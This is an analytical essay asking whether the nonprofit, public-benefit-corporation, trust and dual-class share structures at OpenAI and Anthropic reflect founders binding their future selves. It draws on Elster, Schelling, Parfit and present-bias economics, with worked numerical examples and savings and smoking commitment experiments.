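# Self-binding and time inconsistency as a reason for mission-bound AI company structures

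## Mission-bound AI companies and the self-binding explanation

A mission-bound corporate structure gives legal weight or control rights to a stated public purpose, alongside or above investors' returns. Two leading AI developers have one. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a trust elects most of the board, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. Unlike a slogan, these arrangements have legal weight. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock-market listing, but the words had no legal force, as the Associated Press reporter Barbara Ortutay noted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

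In most start-ups, the founders, the investors or both control the company, and they choose a legal form that will attract money and staff on good terms. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, treats OpenAI and Anthropic as pioneers in moving much of that control to outsiders with no financial interest in the outcome.

Self-binding is one possible explanation for why founders of mission-bound AI companies give away power over their own company. People bind themselves when they restrict a later choice because they expect it to tempt them. On this account, the founders expected profit or a race with rivals to pull them away from their mission, so they limited their own power in advance. Assessing this explanation requires some company law and a few dates.

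### What a board does and whom it serves

Both companies are Delaware corporations. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages a corporation or directs those who manage it, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The certificate, or charter, is the founding document a company files with the state, and founders write many of their departures from the default rules into it.

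Directors leave daily work to executives but have power over a few large decisions. In a start-up, the board hires and fires senior managers, approves budgets and pay, and advises on long-term matters such as a sale of the company (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025). Whoever chooses the directors therefore has indirect power over the chief executive.

Stockholders ordinarily elect the directors. Directors serve one-year terms unless the company has a classified board, where only a fraction of the seats are up for election each time; the judge in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Roven v. Cotter* (1988) treated this as a long-standing principle. The election is the main business of the annual meeting and, according to the teaching note in H2O's *DGCL Sec. 211*, is when stockholders have the most influence over the company. Fan and Nguyen add that in start-ups that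 have raised venture capital, a group of investment firms often holds most of the votes, and investors usually insist on board seats as well.

A director is also a fiduciary, which the course publisher Lumen Learning defines as someone who holds power for another person's benefit. In a conventional Delaware corporation, directors must act for the benefit of the stockholders. They may consider workers, customers or the public only so far as this serves the stockholders' financial interests, according to *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026), a note on a recent case by the law firm Cooley. Stockholders who believe the directors have broken this duty can sue them.

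So a founder who wants a public purpose to affect a company's decisions can change both the duty that directors owe and the votes that elect them. OpenAI and Anthropic have between them used four legal devices to do this.

### Four ways to give a purpose legal weight

**A nonprofit that controls a company.** A nonprofit may earn money, but it has no owners who can take the profits out. Its directors must serve its stated purpose, and charities are overseen by state attorneys general, who have no money in the venture. If a nonprofit holds the controlling interest in a business, it can choose that business's directors, so people with a legal duty to a purpose have final control over the business. OpenAI's founders combined this arrangement with a flexible legal form for the business. Until recently, the business was a limited liability company, and Weiss notes that the owners of such a company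 can easily modify or even remove its managers' fiduciary duties. TIME could therefore report in 2024 that OpenAI's directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders.

A **public benefit corporation (PBC)** is a for-profit company that has stockholders and can pay dividends and list on a stock exchange. The Delaware Code's *Public benefit corporation defined; contents of certificate of incorporation* (2024) defines it as a for-profit corporation intended to produce a public benefit and to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner". Unlike directors of an ordinary corporation, its directors must balance three things, which the statute does not rank: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the particular benefit named in the charter.

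The public benefit corporation form also gives the public little power to enforce a company's mission. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that he knew of no way for the public to sue over a neglected mission, and that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

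Leaving the form is not hard either. Delaware created it in 2013, and since 2020 companies have not needed a supermajority of stockholders to adopt or drop it, according to Cooley. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI developers' safety practices, reports that Elon Musk's AI company xAI registered in Nevada as a standard for-profit in March 2023, amended its charter a month later to become a benefit corporation (Nevada's counterpart of the PBC), and dropped the status in May 2024. The company kept describing itself in court as a benefit corporation for another year.

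The trustees of a **purpose trust** hold property to advance a stated aim, rather than for particular beneficiaries as in an ordinary trust. There are no beneficiaries to sue if the trustees misuse the property, so much depends on who else has the right to hold them to the aim. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes a company announcement that describes Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as a purpose trust under Delaware common law. Its key property is a special share that lets the trustees elect directors but pays nothing.

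A company can issue several classes of stock with different voting rights. Companies usually do this so that founders can sell most of the company but keep most of the votes. In 2025, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

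Unequal voting rights can take power away from a company's founders or secure it for them, and Anthropic uses them for both. One special share gives the trustees the power to elect a majority of the board. Another gives 50.1% of the votes on most other matters to a company that the co-founders own, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before listing. Calling a company's share structure "unusual" therefore leaves open whether it restrains the insiders or protects them.

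### OpenAI and Anthropic, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. According to a passage that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, its founders "initially believed a 501(c)(3) would be the most effective vehicle" for safe and broadly beneficial artificial general intelligence, free of profit incentives. A 501(c)(3) is the American tax category for charities. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work.

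This research turned out to need a lot of money. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" arm, in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which kept control. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used that control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, after investors objected and nearly all of the staff threatened to leave.

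A year later OpenAI's leaders proposed to release the business from the nonprofit altogether, saying they could not otherwise secure the investment they needed. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in, and in May 2025 the nonprofit's chairman withdrew that part of the plan. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a compromise recapitalisation (a rearrangement of who owns and controls what). The business became a PBC, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, renamed OpenAI Foundation, remained in control and held equity then worth about $130 billion.

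All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI. According to TIME, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written most of OpenAI's charter, which commits the laboratory to safe development. The group set up Anthropic as a public benefit corporation in 2021. This determined what directors should weigh, but not who they should be. In 2023 the founders created the trust, which was to gain the power to elect a majority of the board in stages.

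Anthropic filed for a public listing on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November at a valuation of about $2 trillion. The seven co-founders together owned about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to a Reuters calculation in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Even so, the sums give some idea of how large the temptations in this industry might be.

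### The explanation in three claims

As an account of why these structures exist, self-binding amounts to three separate claims:

1. The founders foresaw a temptation: a time when profit, or a rival's lead, would pull against the mission.
2. They foresaw that they themselves might yield to it.
3. They chose the structure in order to stop themselves.

It is easy to believe that they foresaw a temptation. In its charter, which Weiss quotes, OpenAI predicted that its mission would take "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. Israel described the pressure on Anthropic more concretely. He said that a company gains commercially from each week it has the best model on the market, while its safety researchers grow more confident the longer they can test a model before launch. He told TIME that "it was very important to us that we not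 be railroaded" into launching a model whose safety was in doubt.

Founders' doubts about their own future judgment are harder to find in these statements. The word "railroaded" implies pressure from other people. Weiss likewise describes the main goal of both structures as isolating decision-makers from shareholders' demands, which are an outside pressure. The charter's reference to employees comes closer to self-doubt, since a founder who works at the company is an employee, but a general promise about conflicts of interest is not a founder's admission that he might one day make the wrong decision.

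The distinction affects who should hold power. Founders who fear only their investors can keep it themselves, since they think it is safe with them, but founders who fear their own later judgment should give it to someone else.

Three other explanations don't depend on self-doubt. One is that directors who mean to put safety ahead of profit may want legal cover against stockholders' lawsuits. They could want this while doubting only the stockholders' patience. Weiss thinks the worry is overstated. He argues that directors of a conventional corporation can already justify spending on safety as good for long-run value, that courts seldom second-guess them, and that Silicon Valley investors rarely sue because it would hurt their reputations. He may well be right about the law, but founders can act on an exaggerated fear. More importantly, legal cover explains a PBC but not the trust, because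 a trust with the power to elect directors changes who sits on the board without protecting them from lawsuits.

Another explanation is that a visible structure can reassure staff or regulators who may distrust the founders, even if the founders trust themselves completely. If Weiss is correct, though, unfamiliar structures can also put off investors and talented people.

The last is protection from takeover, which founders may want because they consider themselves the right people to be in charge. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Twitter in 2022. He argued that the directors' duty to stockholders would have obliged them to accept so high an offer from Elon Musk even if they had thought him the wrong owner. On 29 July 2026, however, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors, unlike a conventional board, need not seek the best price reasonably available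 when they sell control. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) describes the ruling as the first on PBC directors' fiduciary duties. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) gives the case as *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*.

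Anthropic's filing gives this explanation some support. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the company told investors that its structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer (a bid made directly to stockholders) more difficult. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to move to a classified board, an old defence against hostile bids, once most of the co-founders have left and their special share has lapsed.

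These motives can coexist, and the seven co-founders may not all have had the same one. Public statements are unlikely to show which motives were present, because few people raising billions of dollars would admit to fearing their own weakness. The terms of the structure are better evidence. Founders who want only legal cover or a defence against buyers have no reason to accept terms that bind them even if they later change their minds. But founders who want to reassure others might accept such terms, because a careful audience may demand them. A structure that binds its founders therefore would not prove that they doubted themselves, though one that leaves them free would count heavily against the self-binding explanation.

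## What it means to bind oneself

In Book XII of the *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths. She tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to hear the song himself, they must tie him to the mast, and if he begs them to untie him, they must add more rope. Ulysses follows her advice while he can still think clearly, because he expects to want something different once he hears the song.

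The social theorist Jon Elster took this story as his model in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). For Elster, self-binding, or precommitment, is the main way for people who know they are weak to achieve what a perfectly rational person would achieve without help. His account is stricter than the everyday idea of commitment, which makes it useful for checking whether a company's founders have bound themselves.

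### Elster's five conditions

Elster set out five conditions for self-binding. Rothwell (2017), in *The Constitution of Theseus*, illustrates most of them with a smoker who wants to quit.

1. A person makes one decision now in order to raise the probability of making another decision later. A smoker who tells his friends that he is quitting does this, because he expects their ridicule to hold him to it. A smoker who goes for a walk and forgets his lighter does not, although he smokes just as little. Nor does an AI company that trains a small model only because it can't afford a large one.
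2. If the earlier act changes the options available later, the new set must not include all the old ones. Someone who leaves a bottle of wine to age can still open it on any evening. A company that puts money aside for safety research, in an account its executives can spend on anything, has likewise kept all its options.
3. The earlier decision must set off some causal process in the outside world. This condition excludes what Elster called "decisions to decide", such as a smoker's silent resolve to be strong. It also excludes a private understanding among founders that they will never rush a launch.
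4. The earlier decision must meet less resistance than the later one would have met without it. A smoker who plans to build up his willpower with a punishing gym routine may need as much willpower for the gym as for quitting. Founders who would have to turn away their only investor to get a restrictive structure face a test about as hard as the one they hope to avoid.
5. Binding oneself must be something one does, not something one leaves undone. Elster's reason was that people may prefer to stay in a situation they would never have chosen to enter. A new chief executive who inherits a nonprofit parent, and simply never tries to remove it, has not bound herself.

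The condition about options might seem to rule out companies, since the right combination of votes can amend almost any charter. Rothwell raises this problem for national constitutions. The Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in 1919, banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol in the United States, but Americans repealed it in 1933 and regained that option.

Elster thought people could bind themselves without making an act physically impossible. A smoker who has told his friends he is quitting can still smoke, but he will hear sarcastic comments if he does. Elster thought that changing the rewards in this way was usually more practical than making the act impossible. On this reading, a charter clause can bind founders even if someone can amend it, as long as they can no longer abandon the mission easily or on their own.

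### Devices, and their counterparts in a company

In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), Elster lists the ways people protect themselves from a later choice. They remove options, attach penalties to them, make them available only after a delay, or keep themselves from knowing about them. In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980), the economist Thomas Schelling had already described another tactic, handing the decision to somebody else.

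| Device | In private life | In a company |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an option | Ordering lunch at 9:30, when no other food will be available at noon | Founders give shares irrevocably to a charity, so they can never sell them for their own gain |
| Adding a cost | Telling friends that one has quit smoking | The charter requires a two-thirds vote to drop the mission |
| Imposing a delay | Paying into an account that releases the money only in November | A change to the mission takes effect a year after the vote |
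| Handing the decision to others | Letting a friend police one's calories | Trustees with no stake in the company elect its directors |

Schelling gives the example of Christmas savings accounts, which American banks offered to people who had trouble saving. These accounts sometimes paid less interest than ordinary ones, but customers accepted the lower rate because the bank kept them from withdrawing their money before November. Founders who want to bind themselves should likewise expect drawbacks, such as worse terms from investors who dislike unfamiliar structures.

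Deliberate ignorance is harder to apply to a company. Schelling remarked that the sailors could just as well have put the wax in their own ears, but directors can hardly choose to remain ignorant of takeover offers, since knowing about them is part of their job.

Delay is limited in a different way, because a rule that slows down charter changes does little to prevent a rushed launch unless someone else must approve launches too. Schelling classified bad habits partly by how long others have to intervene between temptation and act, which is only seconds for a smoker with a packet in his pocket. A charter amendment usually needs a board decision and a stockholder vote, so there is time for objections, but executives might launch a finished model within a day.

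Handing the decision to someone else is the most flexible device, but the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubted that it meets Elster's condition about outside causes. A drinker who gives a friend his car keys relies on what the friend decides at midnight, and the friend may have to reconsider if the drinker's child falls ill, so the drinker does not fully control how his arrangement will work. One can reply that the arrangement is meant to take control away from the drinker at midnight. Waldron's point still matters for companies, because the people to whom a founder hands decisions may interpret the mission differently from the founder.

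### Schelling on self-command

Planning for a wish one expects to have later is self-binding only if the plan is meant to frustrate that wish. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, uses the example of a hotel guest. A guest who correctly expects to want to watch a film tonight normally asks for a room with a television. Another guest correctly expects the same wish and therefore asks for a room without one. He would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

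Founders who expect to want more capital in five years are doing ordinary planning if they cultivate investors now. If they instead make that capital harder for themselves to accept, they are practising what Schelling called self-command.

Schelling describes the ordinary planner as having a kind of referee, a "superself" that treats present and future wishes fairly. In problems of self-command he finds no such referee. Different selves take turns in charge, and each may have strong views about what happens during another's turn. He claims only that people act *as if* they had two selves, and he leaves open why their preferences alternate. He is interested in the strategies people use to manage their own future behaviour, much as they manage someone else's. For example, a parent ties mittens on a child who scratches in his sleep, and an adult with the same problem can tie them on himself.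 Schelling proposes the name "egonomics" for the study of such tactics.

One of Schelling's stories suggests that the self that makes a rule may just be the one that doesn't have to suffer under it. As a boy, he admired the polar explorer Admiral Byrd and decided to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He made this decision every evening, while he was warm. In the night he woke up cold, cursed his earlier self and resolved to put the blanket back the next day, but by bedtime he was warm again and left it off. Schelling admitted that he still did not know whether the plan would have done him any good.

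### Binding oneself and binding other people

Many writers have extended the Ulysses story from individuals to nations and treated a constitution as a people's way of binding itself. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster quotes an early version by the philosopher Spinoza, who noted that kings tell their judges to disregard even the king if he orders something against established law. Spinoza's king does bind himself, because the judges will later disobey the same man who gave them the instruction.

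In 1979, Elster came close to accepting the view of constitutions as self-binding, but he later changed his mind. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) credits the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster found the remark too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He pointed out that even Ulysses, who had himself tied up, also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears.

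Elster also came to doubt that constitutions can bind at all, since a society has little outside itself that could enforce them. Companies are better off in this respect. They operate under a legal system that they do not control, and a court can enforce a charter against the people who wrote it, provided that somebody has the right to sue. Seip's remark is the more serious challenge for them, because a clause in a company's charter can restrict four different groups:

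- the founders, as when other people have the power to dismiss a founder from the post of chief executive;
- their successors, who inherit a mission clause that they did not write;
- the investors, who cannot insist that directors of a public benefit corporation consider only their returns;
- outsiders who might buy control, and who would need longer to replace a classified board.

Strictly speaking, a clause is self-binding only if it restricts the founders. A clause restricts whoever would have more freedom without it. Anthropic plans to adopt its classified board once most of its co-founders have left, so that board will mainly restrict other people. Shares that give founders most of the votes restrict everyone except the founders.

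Who is bound by a rule can change over time. A power to dismiss the chief executive binds a founder who holds the post, and years later it binds someone else. A restriction on one group can also give another group more freedom. Elster (2009), in *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, asks whether legislatures that write constitutions are binding themselves or binding others to enlarge their own freedom of action. Founders are in a similar position, since they write the rules and then run the company under them. A structure that restricts investors and buyers but not the founders increases the founders' power.

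Binding successors raises a problem of consent. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a constitution ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people alive today. The question is easier to answer for companies, because a new chief executive can read the charter before she takes the job and resign if she comes to dislike it. The dissertation *Ulysses Rebound* argues that people can have commitments they never chose. That may well be right, and it would help explain why successors should respect a founder's charter, but it would not make a restriction on successors evidence that the founders doubted themselves.

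### Whether several founders can be one self

Unlike Ulysses, who was one man, OpenAI and Anthropic each had several founders. Schelling noted in 1980 that economists had begun a couple of decades earlier to recognise that a board of directors might not decide as a single person would. Elster objects more fundamentally to treating groups as selves. As Rothwell explains it, a divided person still has one part that can plan ahead and restrain the others. A society, which in Elster's phrase has "neither an ego nor an id", lacks such a part because none of its members has a natural claim to speak for the general interest.

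Suppose seven founders vote five to two to give a trust power over their company. The five have bound the other two, who did not bind themselves. The five may also have mixed motives. Schelling asked whether a majority of voters may ban dessert in the dining room if they want to discipline themselves rather than stop others from eating it. Whatever the majority's motive, the people who didn't want the ban also go without dessert.

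Elster allowed that an assembly literally binds itself if it votes unanimously to limit its own power. Unanimity is therefore a reasonable minimum condition for saying that founders bound themselves, but it doesn't show why they voted that way. Each of the seven founders might be fully confident in her own judgment and vote for the trust only because she worries about the other six. The group would have bound itself, since no member could later escape the rule, but each member would have been trying to bind her colleagues.

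This may not matter much to the public, because the restriction works the same way whatever the founders privately believed. It does matter for the claim that founders expected to yield to temptation themselves, so it is worth checking how much each founder gives up. If an outside board can dismiss the chief executive, the founder who holds that post gives up far more than a founder who runs a research team. The research lead's vote for that rule is therefore weak evidence of how she sees her own weaknesses, and much weaker than the chief executive's vote would be.

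### Why the earlier self should prevail

Even one founder who sincerely binds herself faces a question that Pelc (2026) puts to his graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? He orders them to tie him to the mast and later orders them to release him, and both orders are clear. Pelc's essay, *Ulysses Unbound*, is unconnected with Elster's book of the same name.

Sometimes it seems obviously right to override what a person asks for in the moment. Schelling recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which Captain Ahab, who has just lost a leg, begs his men not to let the blacksmith cauterise the wound. They hold him down anyway. Ahab was lucid until the iron touched him and knew what an untreated wound would do, so the men could not dismiss his plea as delirium. Yet nobody thinks they did wrong, and Ahab later shows no resentment. Spinoza also mentions that Ulysses thanked his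 crew for refusing to untie him.

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks as someone else. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to consent.

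The argument for refusing him has three premises:

1. Only the person who received a promise can release someone from it.
2. The wife gave her promise to a young man whose ideals were essential to who he was.
3. The older man has lost those ideals and so is not the same person in the sense that matters.

If all three are true, the older man cannot release her. But the premise that he has become a different person also undermines the young man's authority. If the older man is someone else, the young man gave away another person's land. If he is the same person, he received the promise himself and can release his wife from it. The apparent self-binding therefore either binds someone else or can be cancelled, which is Seip's remark applied to a single life.

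One way to resist this conclusion is to deny that a power of release makes a duty empty. Schaab's *Binding Oneself* argues that people owe duties to their present selves, and that these duties can bind even though those selves can waive them. Another way is to treat identity as a matter of degree. Parfit held that the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later life can weaken gradually. If so, the young man's authority might weaken with them. The wife would have good reason to refuse her husband after one year and much less after thirty. For companies, that would favour rules that become easier to undo over time.

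Psychiatric Ulysses contracts give the earlier self a stronger claim. A person with bipolar disorder may write while she is well that doctors should treat her during a future manic episode even if she then refuses. The idea is ancient. Seneca's *On Anger* describes people who know how they behave when ill and order their servants not to obey them at such times. The patient has usually lived through earlier episodes, so she knows what she is planning for. She may be unable to weigh the decision properly during an episode, but she will probably recover and can then say whether the doctors did what she wanted. Still, she may refuse for a sound reason, such as a side effect she has since discovered, and doctors may mistake her refusal for a symptom.

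Founders resemble the nobleman more than the patient. A chief executive who comes to care more about revenue is not ill, and she may never return to her earlier view or be grateful that she was held to it. Holding her to her earlier decision therefore cannot be justified on the grounds that she has become unable to decide for herself.

People often have no legal way to bind their later selves. Partisan Review (1984), in a discussion of Schelling's work, notes that people cannot have themselves locked up on a "fat farm" (a weight-loss clinic) against their later will, or make a binding agreement to be put to death if their minds deteriorate. Company law is less restrictive, since a founder can permanently transfer her votes to someone else.

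Whether a person should bind herself depends partly on how much more she will know later. Ulysses learns nothing from the Sirens that would make the rocks safer, but founders learn a great deal after they commit. OpenAI's founders, for instance, learned how much money their research would need only after choosing a charity. A person who sets a rule early also has not yet felt how hard it is to follow. Schelling suggested that people who resolve in December to run three miles every morning may not be far-sighted, and may simply have forgotten how unpleasant running is.

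Defenders of the earlier self can answer that a good arrangement lets decisions change with new knowledge but not with new desires. If founders hand a decision to people who see the same facts but do not share the profits, those people can change course when the facts justify it. This answer is strong when new knowledge and new desires are easy to tell apart, but often they aren't. A founder's opinion about how much testing a model needs may change with the value of her shares without her noticing.

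Her crew might also refuse to listen at all, because a tempted person would naturally claim to have learned something. Circe's instruction to add more rope when Ulysses begs works this way. It suits a danger that lasts only while the ship is within earshot of an island, but as a permanent rule for a company it would turn every good argument for change into a reason to reject the change.

A better defence rests on the claims of people other than the two selves. Schelling admits that bystanders have their own stake in whether other people drive carefully or keep their tempers. A founder who promises to put safety first makes that promise to other people, some of whom may take jobs or give money because of it. They have a claim on her whether or not her younger self was wiser. The nobleman's peasants might make the same claim if they had heard about the document and planned their lives around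 it.

None of this justifies a rule that nobody can ever undo. Elster saw the same difficulty in constitutions. Framers who loosen the rules to keep a constitution from becoming a suicide pact may leave it too loose to prevent a suicide. A company's release clause has to strike the same balance. If it requires a waiting period and the agreement of people who would not profit from the change, a founder who has learned something can still argue for the change but cannot decide on it alone.

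## When founders' later preferences change

People usually care less about a benefit the further off it is. Strotz (1955) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that this tendency can make someone abandon a plan even if every forecast behind it proves correct. A founder might therefore break a promise about safety without learning anything new or losing her ideals.

Strotz distinguished two reasons a person might care about drinking a glass of champagne on 26 September. The date may be their birthday, in which case they value the champagne as much in January as in August. Or its value to them may depend on how soon they will drink it, so it rises as the day approaches.

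A person's best plan stays the same over time if each extra year of delay reduces the value of a benefit by the same proportion. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide his spending between 1957 and 1958 will then choose the same division when 1957 arrives. Under any other pattern, the relative importance of the two years changes as they get closer, and so does the best plan. Strotz suspected that most people are born with a pattern that overvalues the near future. He noticed that resolutions tend to start next month, and that the US Army attracted volunteers by letting their service begin with a furlough. He wrote mainly about household spending but allowed that the decision-maker could be a firm.

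Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) expressed this pattern with two numbers, using a formula that Phelps and Pollak had devised in 1968 to describe how generations care about one another. Something that happens now has a weight of 1, something one period away has a weight of βδ, something two periods away βδ², and so on. Delta (δ) measures ordinary patience, or how much of its value something keeps with each further period of delay. Beta (β) is a discount applied once to everything in the future. A person with a beta below 1 has present bias.

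For one of his graphs, Laibson set beta at 0.6 and delta at 0.99. With those values, a benefit loses about 40% of its weight if it is delayed from today to the next period, but only 1% more with each period after that.

### A safety delay in numbers

Suppose a founder decides at date 0 whether her company should hold back its next model for extra testing. The delay would cost 8 in lost sales at date 1 and prevent some accidents at date 2, a benefit she values at 10. Her beta is 0.6 and, for simplicity, her delta is 1.

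At date 0, the cost and benefit of delaying the launch are both in the future, so the founder discounts both. She values the delay at 0.6 × (−8 + 10) = +1.2 and plans to delay. At date 1, the cost is immediate, so she counts it in full but still discounts the benefit. She now values the delay at −8 + (0.6 × 10) = −2, so she launches instead.

Impatience alone would not produce this reversal, as a comparison with two other founders makes clear:

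| Founder | Value of the delay seen from date 0 | Value seen from date 1 | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (β = 1, δ = 1) | +2 | +2 | Plans the delay and carries it out |
| Steadily impatient (β = 1, δ = 0.6) | −1.2 | −2 | Never plans it |
| Present-biased (β = 0.6, δ = 1) | +1.2 | −2 | Plans it, then launches |

If the present-biased founder foresees what she will do, she knows her plan is worth nothing unless something holds her to it. At date 0 she would give up as much as 1.2, perhaps by accepting worse terms from investors, for an arrangement that guaranteed the delay.

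A penalty of more than 2 at date 1 would also keep her from launching early. If the penalty fell at date 2, it would have to exceed about 3.3, because she would discount it like everything else in the future.

Penalties are hard to arrange by contract, however. Laibson notes that a person's later self can renegotiate such a contract, and that American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty unrelated to the other party's loss. A founder who promised a friend a million dollars if she ever rushed a launch could probably refuse to pay, since the friend would have lost nothing. This gives founders one reason to bind themselves through votes and board seats instead.

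### Founders who foresee the reversal and founders who don't

Economists call people who foresee their own reversals "sophisticated" and people who don't "naive". Our founder approves of the delay at date 0 whether or not she is naive. If she is naive, she expects to still approve of it at date 1, so she sees no reason to adopt a binding arrangement. She may sign a sincere statement about putting safety first and believe that nothing more is necessary.

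Strotz thought a person with foresight could either precommit or adopt what he called consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those she will actually follow. Our founder might promise a shorter delay, which gives up 2 at date 1 to gain 3.5 later. At date 0 she values this at only 0.9, but she would still go through with it at date 1, because −2 + (0.6 × 3.5) = +0.1. Binding herself to the full delay is therefore worth only 0.3 more to her than promising the shorter one. So founders who make modest promises without binding themselves may fully understand their weaknesses.

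Many people probably fall between the two types. Suppose our founder thinks her beta at date 1 will be 0.7. She expects to value the delay at −1, so she accepts a penalty of 1.5 for launching early, which she believes will be enough to make her wait. But her beta is really 0.6, so she values the delay at −2. She launches and pays the penalty, which leaves her worse off than if she had made no commitment.

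### Experiments on the demand for commitment

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested whether people will restrict themselves for no reward. Working with a rural bank in the Philippines, they surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and used hypothetical questions to find out whose preferences reversed. A month later they offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a new savings account. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, but clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen.

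Of the 710 clients, 202 (28.4%) opened the account. After a year, the average balance of clients assigned to receive the offer had risen by 81 percentage points relative to the control group. The increase was only 411 pesos (about $8), though this average includes clients who turned the account down. Women whose survey answers showed a reversal were significantly more likely to open it. The pattern among men was similar but too weak to rule out chance.

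The link with the survey answers is the best evidence that some clients wanted the restriction itself. It is less clear that the restriction accounted for the whole effect on saving. Clients also wrote down a savings goal, and 167 of them bought a locked money box to which only the bank had the key. Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that earmarking money for a purpose may have helped people save.

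Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a harsher commitment device on smokers. Those who signed a contract paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test. They got the money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered the contract signed it, but the offered group as a whole was 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. The difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the entire effect came from the 11% who signed, the contract raised their chance of passing by roughly 27 percentage points.

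That would be a large effect, but 66% of those who signed still failed, according to J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*. It adds that nobody knows how much of the benefit came from the money at stake and how much from deposit collectors' frequent visits. Giné and colleagues also disclosed that Karlan was president of a company that offers commitment contracts online and that Zinman sat on its research advisory board.

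The same trial offered other smokers free cards to help them manage cravings. More than 99% accepted the cards, which had no effect on smoking. A mission statement resembles these cards more than the savings contract, because founders can adopt one without giving anything up.

Willingness to commit is also an unreliable sign of foresight. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* summarises a later savings study in the Philippines, in which 42% accepted an account that restricted withdrawals and 27% accepted one that required regular instalments. The study's own paper, also called *When Commitment Fails*, reports that people with more foresight were less likely to sign up and less likely to default. Its explanation is that people with partial foresight choose commitments too weak to hold them, as our founder did with her penalty of 1.5, while people with full foresight are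 more cautious and choose better.

### From savers to founders

In both of the earlier experiments, most people turned down the commitment device. Some may have had no problem with self-control, and others may have had one without recognising it. Strotz suggested that precommitment is also limited by uncertainty. People don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they also want to keep their options open. Founders in a fast-moving industry face far more uncertainty than a family saving for Christmas.

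Low take-up therefore counts against assuming that founders want to bind themselves, or that they do so because binding is the natural response to temptation. It doesn't show that the founders of any particular company didn't want to be bound. People who design an unusual trust for their own company are not a random sample, and they may be more like the 28% who took up the device than the 72% who didn't. But their choice alone can't show that they predicted their own behaviour accurately, and to judge that, one has to look at how strongly the trust binds them.

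The comparison has other limits. A saver locks up her own money and gets all of it back, whereas much of the benefit of a founder's restraint goes to strangers. The bank loses nothing by refusing the saver an early withdrawal, but a founder's guardians may see the company fail if they refuse what its staff or investors want. The savings experiment also followed people for a year, while a company's mission may have to last for decades.

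Even a real reversal in a company's behaviour might have a cause other than time inconsistency. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, model borrowers whose patience varies randomly from period to period. These borrowers make a plan for each level of patience and follow it, so their preferences are consistent over time. Yet in the model, borrowers who take their money early get worse terms, a feature of loan contracts that other economists had attributed to present bias. A founder could likewise intend from the start to delay launches in calm years and hurry them when cash is short. An outsider who saw only the rushed launch might mistake it for a broken resolution.

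### Slow changes of value

Present bias leaves a person's long-range preferences intact. The founder who has just cancelled one delay at date 1 would still approve a similar one starting at date 2, because at date 1 she values that later delay at +1.2. She might even vote for a rule that requires it.

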